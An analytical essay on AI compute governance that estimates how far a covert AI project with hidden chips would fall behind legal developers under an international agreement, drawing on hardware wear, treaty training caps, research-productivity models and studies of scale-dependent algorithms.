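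A covert project could slow the decline by keeping some chips switched off as spares, running the others below full speed, or repairing broken servers with parts from ones beyond repair. It would also keep using chips that a company would retire because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. The age at which companies replace their chips therefore doesn't show how long a chip can physically last. But a covert project couldn't safely return a faulty server to the manufacturer, who might ask where it had been.

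Hardware wear barely affects the relative gap under Plan A, because legal compute grows so much faster. Wear matters far more to whether the covert project can ever build something dangerous. The team expects that to take the project more than a decade, and if it loses 99 per cent of its hardware in that time, it may never succeed.

Older chips also fall behind in ways that H100e doesn't measure. Epoch calculates H100e from a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, or 16-bit if the chip can't do 8-bit, and leaves out memory and communication between chips. When Epoch included these in a separate index, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. So the average H100e in the world's stock had become about 1.8 times as good at running agents. A hidden stock that nobody can add to wouldn't get any further improvement of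 this kind.

### If the agreement caps training

The gap widens like this only if the agreement lets legal developers expand. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft for MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead suggest banning all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, by the estimate in *AI 2027*. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. The treaty would limit clusters outside monitored sites to 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025.

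If an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its peak of 10^15 operations a second, a cluster of 16 needs about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. An owner who kept to the chip limit could therefore break the training limit only very slowly, unless they linked several clusters.

A covert project with more chips could easily exceed the largest legal run. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, about 290 H100s could perform the legal maximum of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The scenario's 500,000 could do it in less than an hour and a half, and in 100 days they could complete a run about 1,700 times as large.

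Under the treaty, the hardware gap would be a poor guide to who was ahead. People could go on using existing AI models, so legal companies could still own 100 times as many chips as the covert project, but they couldn't use them to train a large new model. The covert project could therefore train the most capable AI in the world with a hundredth of the hardware. Scher and colleagues don't expect legal developers to stay ahead of a covert project, and rely instead on finding the hidden chips, restricting research into better algorithms, and punishing violations. Their enforcement measures begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means.

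### Should legal compute grow?

One critic of Plan A, commenting on the announcement, favored capping compute because chips, factories and lithography machines are physical objects that a government can count and control. He expected regulators who tried to slow algorithmic research to get stuck in disputes over what each company had published, and doubted that they could slow progress by more than a factor of two. He proposed destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. If the deal then failed, he thought the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced AI again. A second commenter thought heavy restrictions on the supply of compute might be enough on their own to gain 15 to 30 years.

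*Additional Research for Plan A*, the post on work still to do, accepts part of this argument. One author writes there that a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms would be more enforceable. Fewer chips would also mean fewer experiments everywhere, so legal developers would produce fewer new methods for a covert project to copy.

The drawback is that a cap makes each hidden chip more valuable. A legal developer with 50 million H100e would have 500 times as much hardware as a covert cluster of 100,000. If the world had destroyed most of its chips, the same cluster might be the largest anywhere. The team member who raised this problem imagined a covert project that had improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold by 2040 and was a few years from automating AI research, while governments were still negotiating how to restart legal development. He didn't think the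 team's model clearly favoured either plan.

Wear would favour a cap, because a covert project couldn't replace its failed chips if no factories were making new ones. Another commenter expected the project's stock to shrink further through leaks, changes of leadership and the temptation to sell chips to a buy-back programme. A cap therefore looks most dangerous in its early years, when most of the hidden chips still work and the legal ones are already gone.

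Tom Davidson of Forethought is more worried about the legal stock, because companies could turn compute built for permitted work to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. Plan A tries to prevent an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI systems faster and faster. By Davidson's reading of the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore be about 25 times as fast and take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

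More companies and countries would also have enough hardware to start one. A government that suspected a rival of doing so might decide to go first.

The calculation probably overstates the speed. A reader replying to Forethought objected that some work, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, takes time no matter how many chips a developer has. This makes a one-day explosion hard to believe, though one that took two months instead of a year would still leave governments very little time to respond.

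Plan A would deter the United States and China from breaking their deal through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy its rival's data centres.

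Davidson doubts that a government could detect a violation and act on it within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. The government would lose its own data centres too if it carried out the threat, and the violator might already have copied its models and methods to safety. Both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, which by the late 2030s could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Destroying the legal data centres would also remove the hardware that had kept a covert project behind, so its chips would compete only with whatever each country had kept in protected storage.

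The strength of the objection depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson says that speeding up an intelligence explosion adds little risk if you already think it is 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction. But he says the extra chips could make matters much worse if you put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and think a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion.

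He leans towards starting with a ban on new compute and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but they would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy valuable data centres once they were built. He isn't sure, because he also thinks progress through compute is probably safer. With more hardware, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller ones that reason in a form people can't follow.

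He also concedes that software, unlike hardware, is likely to leak to covert projects. If legal developers stopped adding chips, the hardware gap would stay near its starting value, perhaps 100 to 1 or 36 to 1, and any further progress they made would come from methods that a covert project might be able to copy.

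## Does a project with less hardware discover fewer algorithms?

A covert project that could copy nothing would have to find every improvement to its methods itself, with less compute for testing ideas than a legal project has. Epoch AI expects that if companies' compute grows more slowly, they will run fewer or smaller experiments and find it harder to discover new algorithms. In practice a covert project would borrow methods from legal ones, but assuming it can't makes the effect of hardware easier to see.

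### The research equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With experiment compute (the compute a project spends on testing ideas) as the input, the model becomes

dA/dt = k × C^a × A^(1−b)

Here *A* is training efficiency, *dA/dt* is how fast it rises, and *C* is experiment compute. The constant *k* covers everything else, including the number and skill of the project's researchers. The exponent *a* is the compute elasticity of research, which means that 1 per cent more experiment compute speeds up progress by about *a* per cent. With *a* = 0.5, a project needs four times the compute to progress twice as fast.

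The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a project with fixed resources improves by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, it improves by the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage improvement shrinks over time.

Suppose both projects keep their experiment compute constant. Moving the terms in A to one side gives

A^(b−1) dA = k × C^a dt

and integrating from the starting value A(0) gives

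A(t)^b = A(0)^b + b × k × C^a × t

The starting value matters less as time passes, and eventually A is close to (b × k × C^a × t)^(1/b). If the two projects differ only in their compute, then k, b and t cancel when one is divided by the other. The efficiency gap therefore tends to

A(legal) / A(covert) → R^(a/b)

where R is the legal project's experiment compute divided by the covert project's. With R = 100, a = 0.5 and b = 1, the efficiency gap tends to 10. The legal project also has 100 times the hardware, so its lead in effective compute tends to 100 × 10 = 1,000.

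The efficiency gap approaches 10 slowly. If both projects start at A = 1 and the legal one triples its efficiency in the first year, then with b = 1 the legal project adds 2 every year and the covert project adds 0.2. The gap is 2.5 after one year, 5.5 after five and 7 after ten, and it takes 40 years to reach 9.

The efficiency gap grows faster if the legal project keeps buying chips. If the legal project's experiment compute rose 2.6-fold a year and the covert project's stayed level, the efficiency gap would be about 21-fold after five years. The compute gap would by then be about 12,000-fold, for which the square-root formula gives an efficiency gap of 109-fold. The efficiency gap would be far smaller than that because the legal project would have found many of its methods in earlier years, when it had less compute.

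R can also be smaller than the hardware gap because a legal developer uses some of its chips to serve customers. If R is 50 instead of 100, the long-run efficiency gap falls from 10 to about 7.

The case without diminishing returns (b = 0) shows how much the efficiency gap depends on a. Each project's efficiency then grows by a steady percentage, and the covert project's growth rate is the legal project's divided by R^a. The table assumes that R is 100 and the legal project triples its efficiency every year. Tripling is a common estimate of the recent pace, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year.

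| Compute elasticity (a) | Covert project's gain per year | Efficiency gap after one year | Efficiency gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12-fold | 2.7 | 140 |
| 0.25 | 1.42-fold | 2.1 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 2.0-fold | 1.5 | 8 |

With no diminishing returns, the gap grows without limit, but the available estimates put b close to 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages results from three fields of AI research and gets 1.01. The table is therefore more useful for comparing values of a than for predicting a gap.

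### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. All 36 appear in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of their time. For each innovation, Barnett, who works at MIRI, estimated the total computation used to train the models in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the paper gave enough detail.

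The 36 innovations took very different amounts of compute. The Transformer, the network design that most language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The innovation that used the most compute, a way of training models to predict several words at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much. Nine needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

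Among the other 27, computation per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The hardware researchers used roughly doubled each year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. A cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. MIRI campaigns for limits on compute, so its researchers had no obvious reason to want this result.

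The hidden stock in the *Plan A* scenario is far above these caps. The experiments Barnett counted for all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 500,000 H100e could repeat them in about two hours. If unpublished failed attempts took a hundred times as much compute, repeating them too would take about nine days.

New algorithms may take more compute to discover over time. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation that needs substantial computation will take about 10^24 FLOP. The covert project could still perform that much computation 17 times a day. But if the requirement kept growing 2.5-fold a year for another decade, the median would reach about 10^28 FLOP and occupy all 500,000 chips for more than a year and a half. That extrapolation is weak, because the trend describes how much compute researchers with growing budgets chose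 to use, which may be more than they needed.

Barnett's list also gives a crude estimate of the elasticity a, roughly 0.1. All 36 innovations fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 24 fit under 10^22, and 14 fit under 10^20. Each hundredfold cut removes between a third and about two fifths of the remaining innovations, close to the share that an elasticity of 0.1 implies.

This estimate is probably too low. The list leaves out failed experiments, and many of the papers it draws on tested an idea only at small scale, leaving others to run larger tests. The list also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. A cap on the compute used for each idea is also less restrictive than a smaller total budget, because a project with a hundredth of the compute has to choose which of the ideas under the cap to try first. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*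 that the methods that improve large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, the innovations that a cap removes are worth more than the ones it leaves.

A project scattered over many small sites would also struggle to test methods for spreading a training run over many processors. Of the 23 innovations for which Barnett could estimate the hardware, seven used more than 16 H100s' worth of chips at once, and nearly all of those seven were methods of this kind. The project's researchers might, however, develop other methods for linking distant sites.

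### What spending implies about compute

Company budgets give another estimate of a. A company that spends its research money sensibly will move it between staff and compute until the last dollar on each buys the same progress. Under that assumption, an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. If two thirds of the money goes on compute, 1 per cent more compute adds about 0.67 per cent to the total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when companies get this balance wrong, the shares still show what the companies believe.

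Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for between 59 and 75 per cent of research spending at a leading AI company, and use 67 per cent. This is unusual, because labour accounts for around 70 per cent of research and development spending in general, according to figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

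Ho and Whitfill also give growth rates from which a/b can be worked out. In natural logarithms, OpenAI's compute spending grew by about 1.3 a year after late 2022 and its staff by 0.85, while training efficiency in language models rose by about 1.1. Weighted by their shares of spending, compute and staff together grew by 1.15 a year. Hence

a/b ≈ 0.67 × 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.64

With R = 100, the efficiency gap would tend to 100^0.64, or about 19, nearly twice the gap in the reference example. This uses the estimate of threefold annual progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, which would put the gap between 6 and about 120.

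The calculation gives both projects the same number of equally good researchers. A covert project would probably have fewer, since every extra person might expose it. If it had a tenth of the legal project's staff, the efficiency gap would double to about 39.

Ho and Whitfill warn that the estimate compares OpenAI's spending with the progress of the whole field, including academics whose budgets probably grew more slowly. Counting their work would make research look more productive and raise a/b. There is also a bias in the other direction. Chan and colleagues note that compute and algorithms improved together, so some of the progress credited to research may have depended on larger training runs. A project that couldn't scale up would have gained less from the same research, whatever its value of a.

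Barnett's list points to an elasticity near 0.1 and company budgets to one near 0.6, largely because they measure different things. The published experiments show how much compute it takes to demonstrate one successful idea. A company's budget also covers failures, repeated tests at larger sizes, and trying many ideas at once to find the good ones sooner. By an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on work other than final training runs. A covert project would also have to spend compute on failures, so the budget figure is the better guide. However, that figure describes the effect of small changes at companies with plenty of chips, and it may not hold for a hundredfold cut.

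### Can researchers replace experiments?

If experiments became scarce, researchers could think harder about which ones to run. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, a project can make up for lost compute fairly well with more or better thinking. When it is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits progress. At 0, extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing.

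The table shows how far research effort falls when a project loses 99 per cent of its experiment compute but keeps all its staff. It assumes compute initially takes two thirds of spending. The last column gives the constant elasticity that would produce the same fall, if progress is proportional to research effort.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in research effort | Equivalent value of a |
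|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5-fold | 0.35 |
| 1 | 22-fold | 0.67 |
| 0 | 100-fold | 1 |

With b = 1, the efficiency gap would eventually approach the numbers in the middle column. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a value of 1 for its main model, as Ho and Whitfill do in their baseline. The highest and lowest values in the table both come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

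Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. The companies responded by using far more compute per employee, which suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, at 2.58.

Another version of the analysis allowed for the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies kept spending more on these experiments as their price rose, as would be expected if researchers couldn't do without them. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

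The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to be informative. If a small test predicts how a method will perform in a large model, researchers can experiment with little compute, and labour can replace much of it. If only tests near frontier scale are informative, a shortage of compute is very hard to overcome.

The data are too limited to settle this, with only 27 yearly observations and no separate figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate isn't very stable either. It fell to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently. Cunningham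 and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

In the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's equation, the number of useful experiments is research compute divided by the project's own training compute. A covert project with a hundredth of the legal project's hardware could therefore run as many near-frontier experiments if it made its training runs a hundred times smaller. It would lose research effort only if it tried to find methods for models as large as its rival's. Methods suited to small models might be less valuable, but a shortage of experiments would no longer explain the covert project's lower efficiency.

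Tom Davidson thinks labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than in most industries. His *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing and puts the figure for AI research between about 0.83 and 1. AI researchers can design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and extrapolate from small models, while a washing machine factory has no real equivalent to these methods. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

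His best evidence comes from the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. Yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down, which is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero.

Chan and colleagues are less sure. They agree that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but say that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. If experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, better algorithms don't relieve the compute shortage, because they reduce the compute needed for both by the same proportion.

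Even Davidson's range for σ leaves a covert project in difficulty. At the low end, a σ of 0.83, and with labour and compute equally important at the start, he calculates that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up progress about 32-fold. A project with a hundredth of the compute would have a hundredth of that ceiling, so even with unlimited researchers it would progress at about a third of the legal project's ordinary pace. If σ were 0.87, it would roughly match that pace. No measurement of AI research is nearly precise enough to distinguish those two values.

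A commenter on Davidson's post objected to using this kind of model at all. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human labour by three or four. If labour were such a poor substitute for compute, extra researchers in the early years should have achieved almost nothing, which the commenter found implausible.

### When the researchers are AI systems

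Most of this evidence comes from human researchers. AI systems now do a growing share of the work, and a project with less hardware can run fewer of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's systems. With a hundredth of that compute, a covert project could run the equivalent of between 20,000 and 2 million. That would be more researchers than any AI company employs now, and none of them could defect.

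Automating research would worsen a covert project's relative position. It can hope to hire as many human experts as a legal project, but it can't run as many AI researchers on a hundredth of the chips. It would then have a hundredth of the labour as well as a hundredth of the experiment compute, which in Whitfill and Wu's model means a hundredth of the research effort, whatever the value of σ. Less efficient algorithms would widen the gap in AI researchers further, unless the agreement also restricted how far legal developers could automate their research.

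For now, the gains from automated research seem to level off quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. A covert project couldn't yet rely on such agents to make up for experiments it lacked the hardware to run.

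Models of automated research often leave out experiments. Chan and colleagues do so in their calculations, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's roles to later work. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments on the research process itself, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and counting their discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

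### Does scarcity make researchers more efficient?

Everything so far assumes that a covert project would do the same kind of research as a legal one, only less of it. Barnett thinks researchers short of compute would work differently. They would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner, and perhaps look for innovations that take less compute to develop.

DeepSeek is the usual example. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the company seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. But 12 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from other organisations, and he thinks the list overstates DeepSeek's own share because companies tend to cite themselves.

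Four of DeepSeek's five innovations are among the eight of the 36 that took the most compute to develop, partly because they are recent. The company made good use of limited hardware, but it still ran large experiments.

Cutting waste in experiments also has a limited effect on the gap. Suppose a covert project learned three times as much from each unit of experiment compute. A hundredfold disadvantage would shrink to 33-fold, and with a = 0.5 and b = 1 the long-run efficiency gap would fall from 10 to about 6. To close the gap, the project would have to learn a hundred times as much from each unit. A project can eliminate the same waste only once, and the legal project could adopt the same habits if they proved worthwhile.

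A shortage of compute could matter more by changing what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress mostly helped large training runs. They suggest this may be because companies expected to keep scaling up and so had little reason to look for methods that suit small ones. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might find algorithms that make better and better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

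## Do the same algorithms help a small project less?

A covert project could know every method that a legal project uses and still train less efficiently because it has less hardware. Some methods save the same share of compute whatever the size of the training run. Others, called scale-dependent algorithms, save more in larger runs, so they most benefit developers with the most hardware.

### Two curves with different slopes

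Researchers often compare training methods by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. Loss falls as training compute rises, but never below a certain floor, because text is partly unpredictable. Above that floor, it roughly follows a power law:

loss above the floor = B × C^(−p)

Here C is training compute, B is a constant, and p is how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship between loss and compute is a straight line with steepness p. A method that saves the same share of compute at every scale shifts the line sideways, while one that saves a larger share at larger scales makes it steeper.

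Suppose an old method has the exponent p and a new one has the exponent q. The gain from the new method is the number of times more compute the old one would need to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain(C) = K × C^(q/p − 1)

where K is a constant. If q equals p, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute. When two projects both use the new method and one has R times the training compute, K cancels and the larger project's gain is R^(q/p − 1) times the smaller one's.

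*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates these slopes at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main design for language models before it. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, while a Transformer can process all the words at once during training. The table applies the paper's fitted curves to two training runs, one 100 times the size of the other.

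| Training compute | LSTM's loss above the floor | Transformer's loss above the floor | Compute an LSTM needs to match the Transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 3.92 | 3.47 | 6.2 × 10^15 FLOP | 6.2 |
| 10^17 FLOP | 2.88 | 2.26 | 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP | 37 |

The larger run gains six times as much from the same method. This ratio is the same for any two runs a hundredfold apart, as long as the lines stay straight, but it is sensitive to the slopes. If a different LSTM slope made the gap between the two slopes a quarter smaller or larger, the ratio would be about 3 or 12.

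### Explaining a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and others. Ho's team had used data on hundreds of language models to calculate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The first test was a set of ablation experiments, in which researchers replace one part of a working system at a time to see how much it contributes. Gundlach and colleagues used a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss after each replacement. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that rescales the numbers inside each layer. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of marking each word's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. Most of the other changes gave less than 1.2-fold.

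Together, these changes gave less than the product of their separate gains. The four made since the first Transformers should have given a 3.55-fold gain but gave only 1.33-fold. All the changes tested, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of 21.7-fold. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate each one's contribution.

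Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates of their gains from other papers: twofold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These brought the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, to see whether the gains grew with scale. The four newer changes and the optimiser barely altered the Transformer's scaling slope, but the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer altered the slope a great deal. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, that switch alone gave a 352-fold efficiency gain.

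The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided their compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the model and the text should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that following the newer advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels, but by only about 1.3 at a hundredth of that level. This assumes that developers had followed the older advice, which is unclear for many models.

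Changes that help equally at every scale contribute a further factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold and leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, the same eleven years of research would have improved training efficiency only about 20-fold.

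An earlier version of the study gave somewhat different totals, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports as 21,400-fold by 2025 for developers whose compute kept growing and 155-fold for anyone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The exact totals in both versions are sensitive to assumptions. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope up and down by 25 per cent, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their total ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold.

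Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, and that the slopes might change over that range. The LSTM's slope is less certain than the Transformer's. As the paper acknowledges, researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers well and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the difference.

### Which methods need scale?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two classes. Compute-independent methods give similar gains at low and high compute. Compute-dependent methods give large gains at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute. This research is the basis for Josephson's claim that the methods that improve large models most also take the most compute to find.

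The team first classified seven methods using published results. It then tested five of them on nanoGPT, a small public implementation of OpenAI's GPT-2, in versions with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Each gain in the table is the compute needed without the method divided by the compute needed with it, so a value below 1 means the method increased the compute needed.

| Method | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
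|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each word is compared with only some earlier words) | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (mark each word's position) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
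| Layer normalisation (rescales numbers inside the network) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (uses a chip's memory better) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Both compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, though, because both methods gave the larger model a lower final loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. Correcting this would strengthen the case that the methods improve with scale.

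The label "compute-independent" fits its methods less well, because their combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. If the gain kept shrinking as models grew, these methods would help a small project more than a large one. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team stopped each run after 50,000 steps, while a full-size run takes about 600,000.

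Both studies find that the largest gain came from the Transformer and grew with compute, while changes such as rotary embeddings gave modest gains even in tiny models. They disagree about mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a constant twofold gain and Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent. Forethought agrees with Sanderson and colleagues, citing one estimate of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both cited papers the gain keeps growing with compute. If that is right, even more of past progress was scale-dependent than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

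Their agreement is weaker evidence because neither study used large models. By Epoch AI's account, Gundlach and colleagues' runs used at most about 10^18 FLOP. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 500 million times as much. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip several generations old. The larger nanoGPT model had about a six-thousandth as many weights as DeepSeek-V3. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers and has driven much of the progress since 2024.

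### Better data may favour small models

Some improvements probably help a small project more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from the same years. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

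Patel and Han suspect that the gain from data would be smaller in a large model. A small model can absorb only so much, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb poorer text as well. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper that claims that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

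The other two studies held the data fixed, so their results leave out this effect. A project with less compute would gain less from architectures with steeper scaling but might gain more from cleaner text. Nobody has measured the two effects together at the scale of a frontier model, so it isn't clear how far one would offset the other.

### Software made for particular hardware

Nearly every large developer uses FlashAttention because it saves time, though it hardly reduces the number of operations in a training run. A modern AI chip calculates much faster than it can fetch data from its main memory, so it spends much of its time waiting for data during attention, the step in which a Transformer compares words with one another. FlashAttention splits the work into blocks that fit into a small, fast memory on the chip. It cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from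 484 to 320 minutes.

Gains of this kind count as part of the compute gap because they raise the share of a chip's peak speed that a project achieves, so the same chips perform more FLOP in a month. If a legal project ran at 40 per cent of peak speed and a covert one at 20 per cent, a 100-fold gap in hardware would become a 200-fold gap in training compute, even if both used identical algorithms.

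A covert project could easily fall behind in this way. Engineers write such software for the memory layout of particular chips, and legal developers would keep tuning theirs for each new generation. A covert project with hidden Nvidia chips could run the public software that existed when the deal began, but the project's own staff would have to write any later improvements. Huawei's Ascend chips would need different versions from the start.

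Mixing chips can waste more. A cluster of 1,000 H100s and 1,000 older chips that are a third as fast has a total capacity of about 1,333 H100e. But if a training job is split equally among the chips, and every chip has to finish its share before the next step begins, the H100s spend two thirds of their time waiting and the cluster does the work of only 667 H100s. The project could recover most of the loss by giving the slower chips smaller shares or using them for experiments, but it would need good engineers to do so, and a secret project can't advertise for them.

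How much an algorithm saves also depends on the connections between chips. A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by sending each word to only a few of its specialised sub-networks, but the cluster still has to store all of them and move data quickly between them. Legal developers can do this in single systems of more than 100,000 chips, like those described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A project scattered over thousands of small sites would probably have to choose designs that need less communication, and would lose part of the saving.

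Patel and Han argue that much model research was valuable mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable, by keeping long training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A project with small clusters would have less need of those methods, so it would gain little from them.

### At a hundredfold hardware gap

A covert project would still have enough compute to use today's methods. The scenario's 500,000 H100e could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is 17,000 times the 10^23 FLOP above which Sanderson and colleagues expect mixture of experts to work best. DeepSeek-V3's final training run, which used several of the compute-dependent methods, took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. If an H800 counts as one H100e, the covert project could repeat the run in under six hours.

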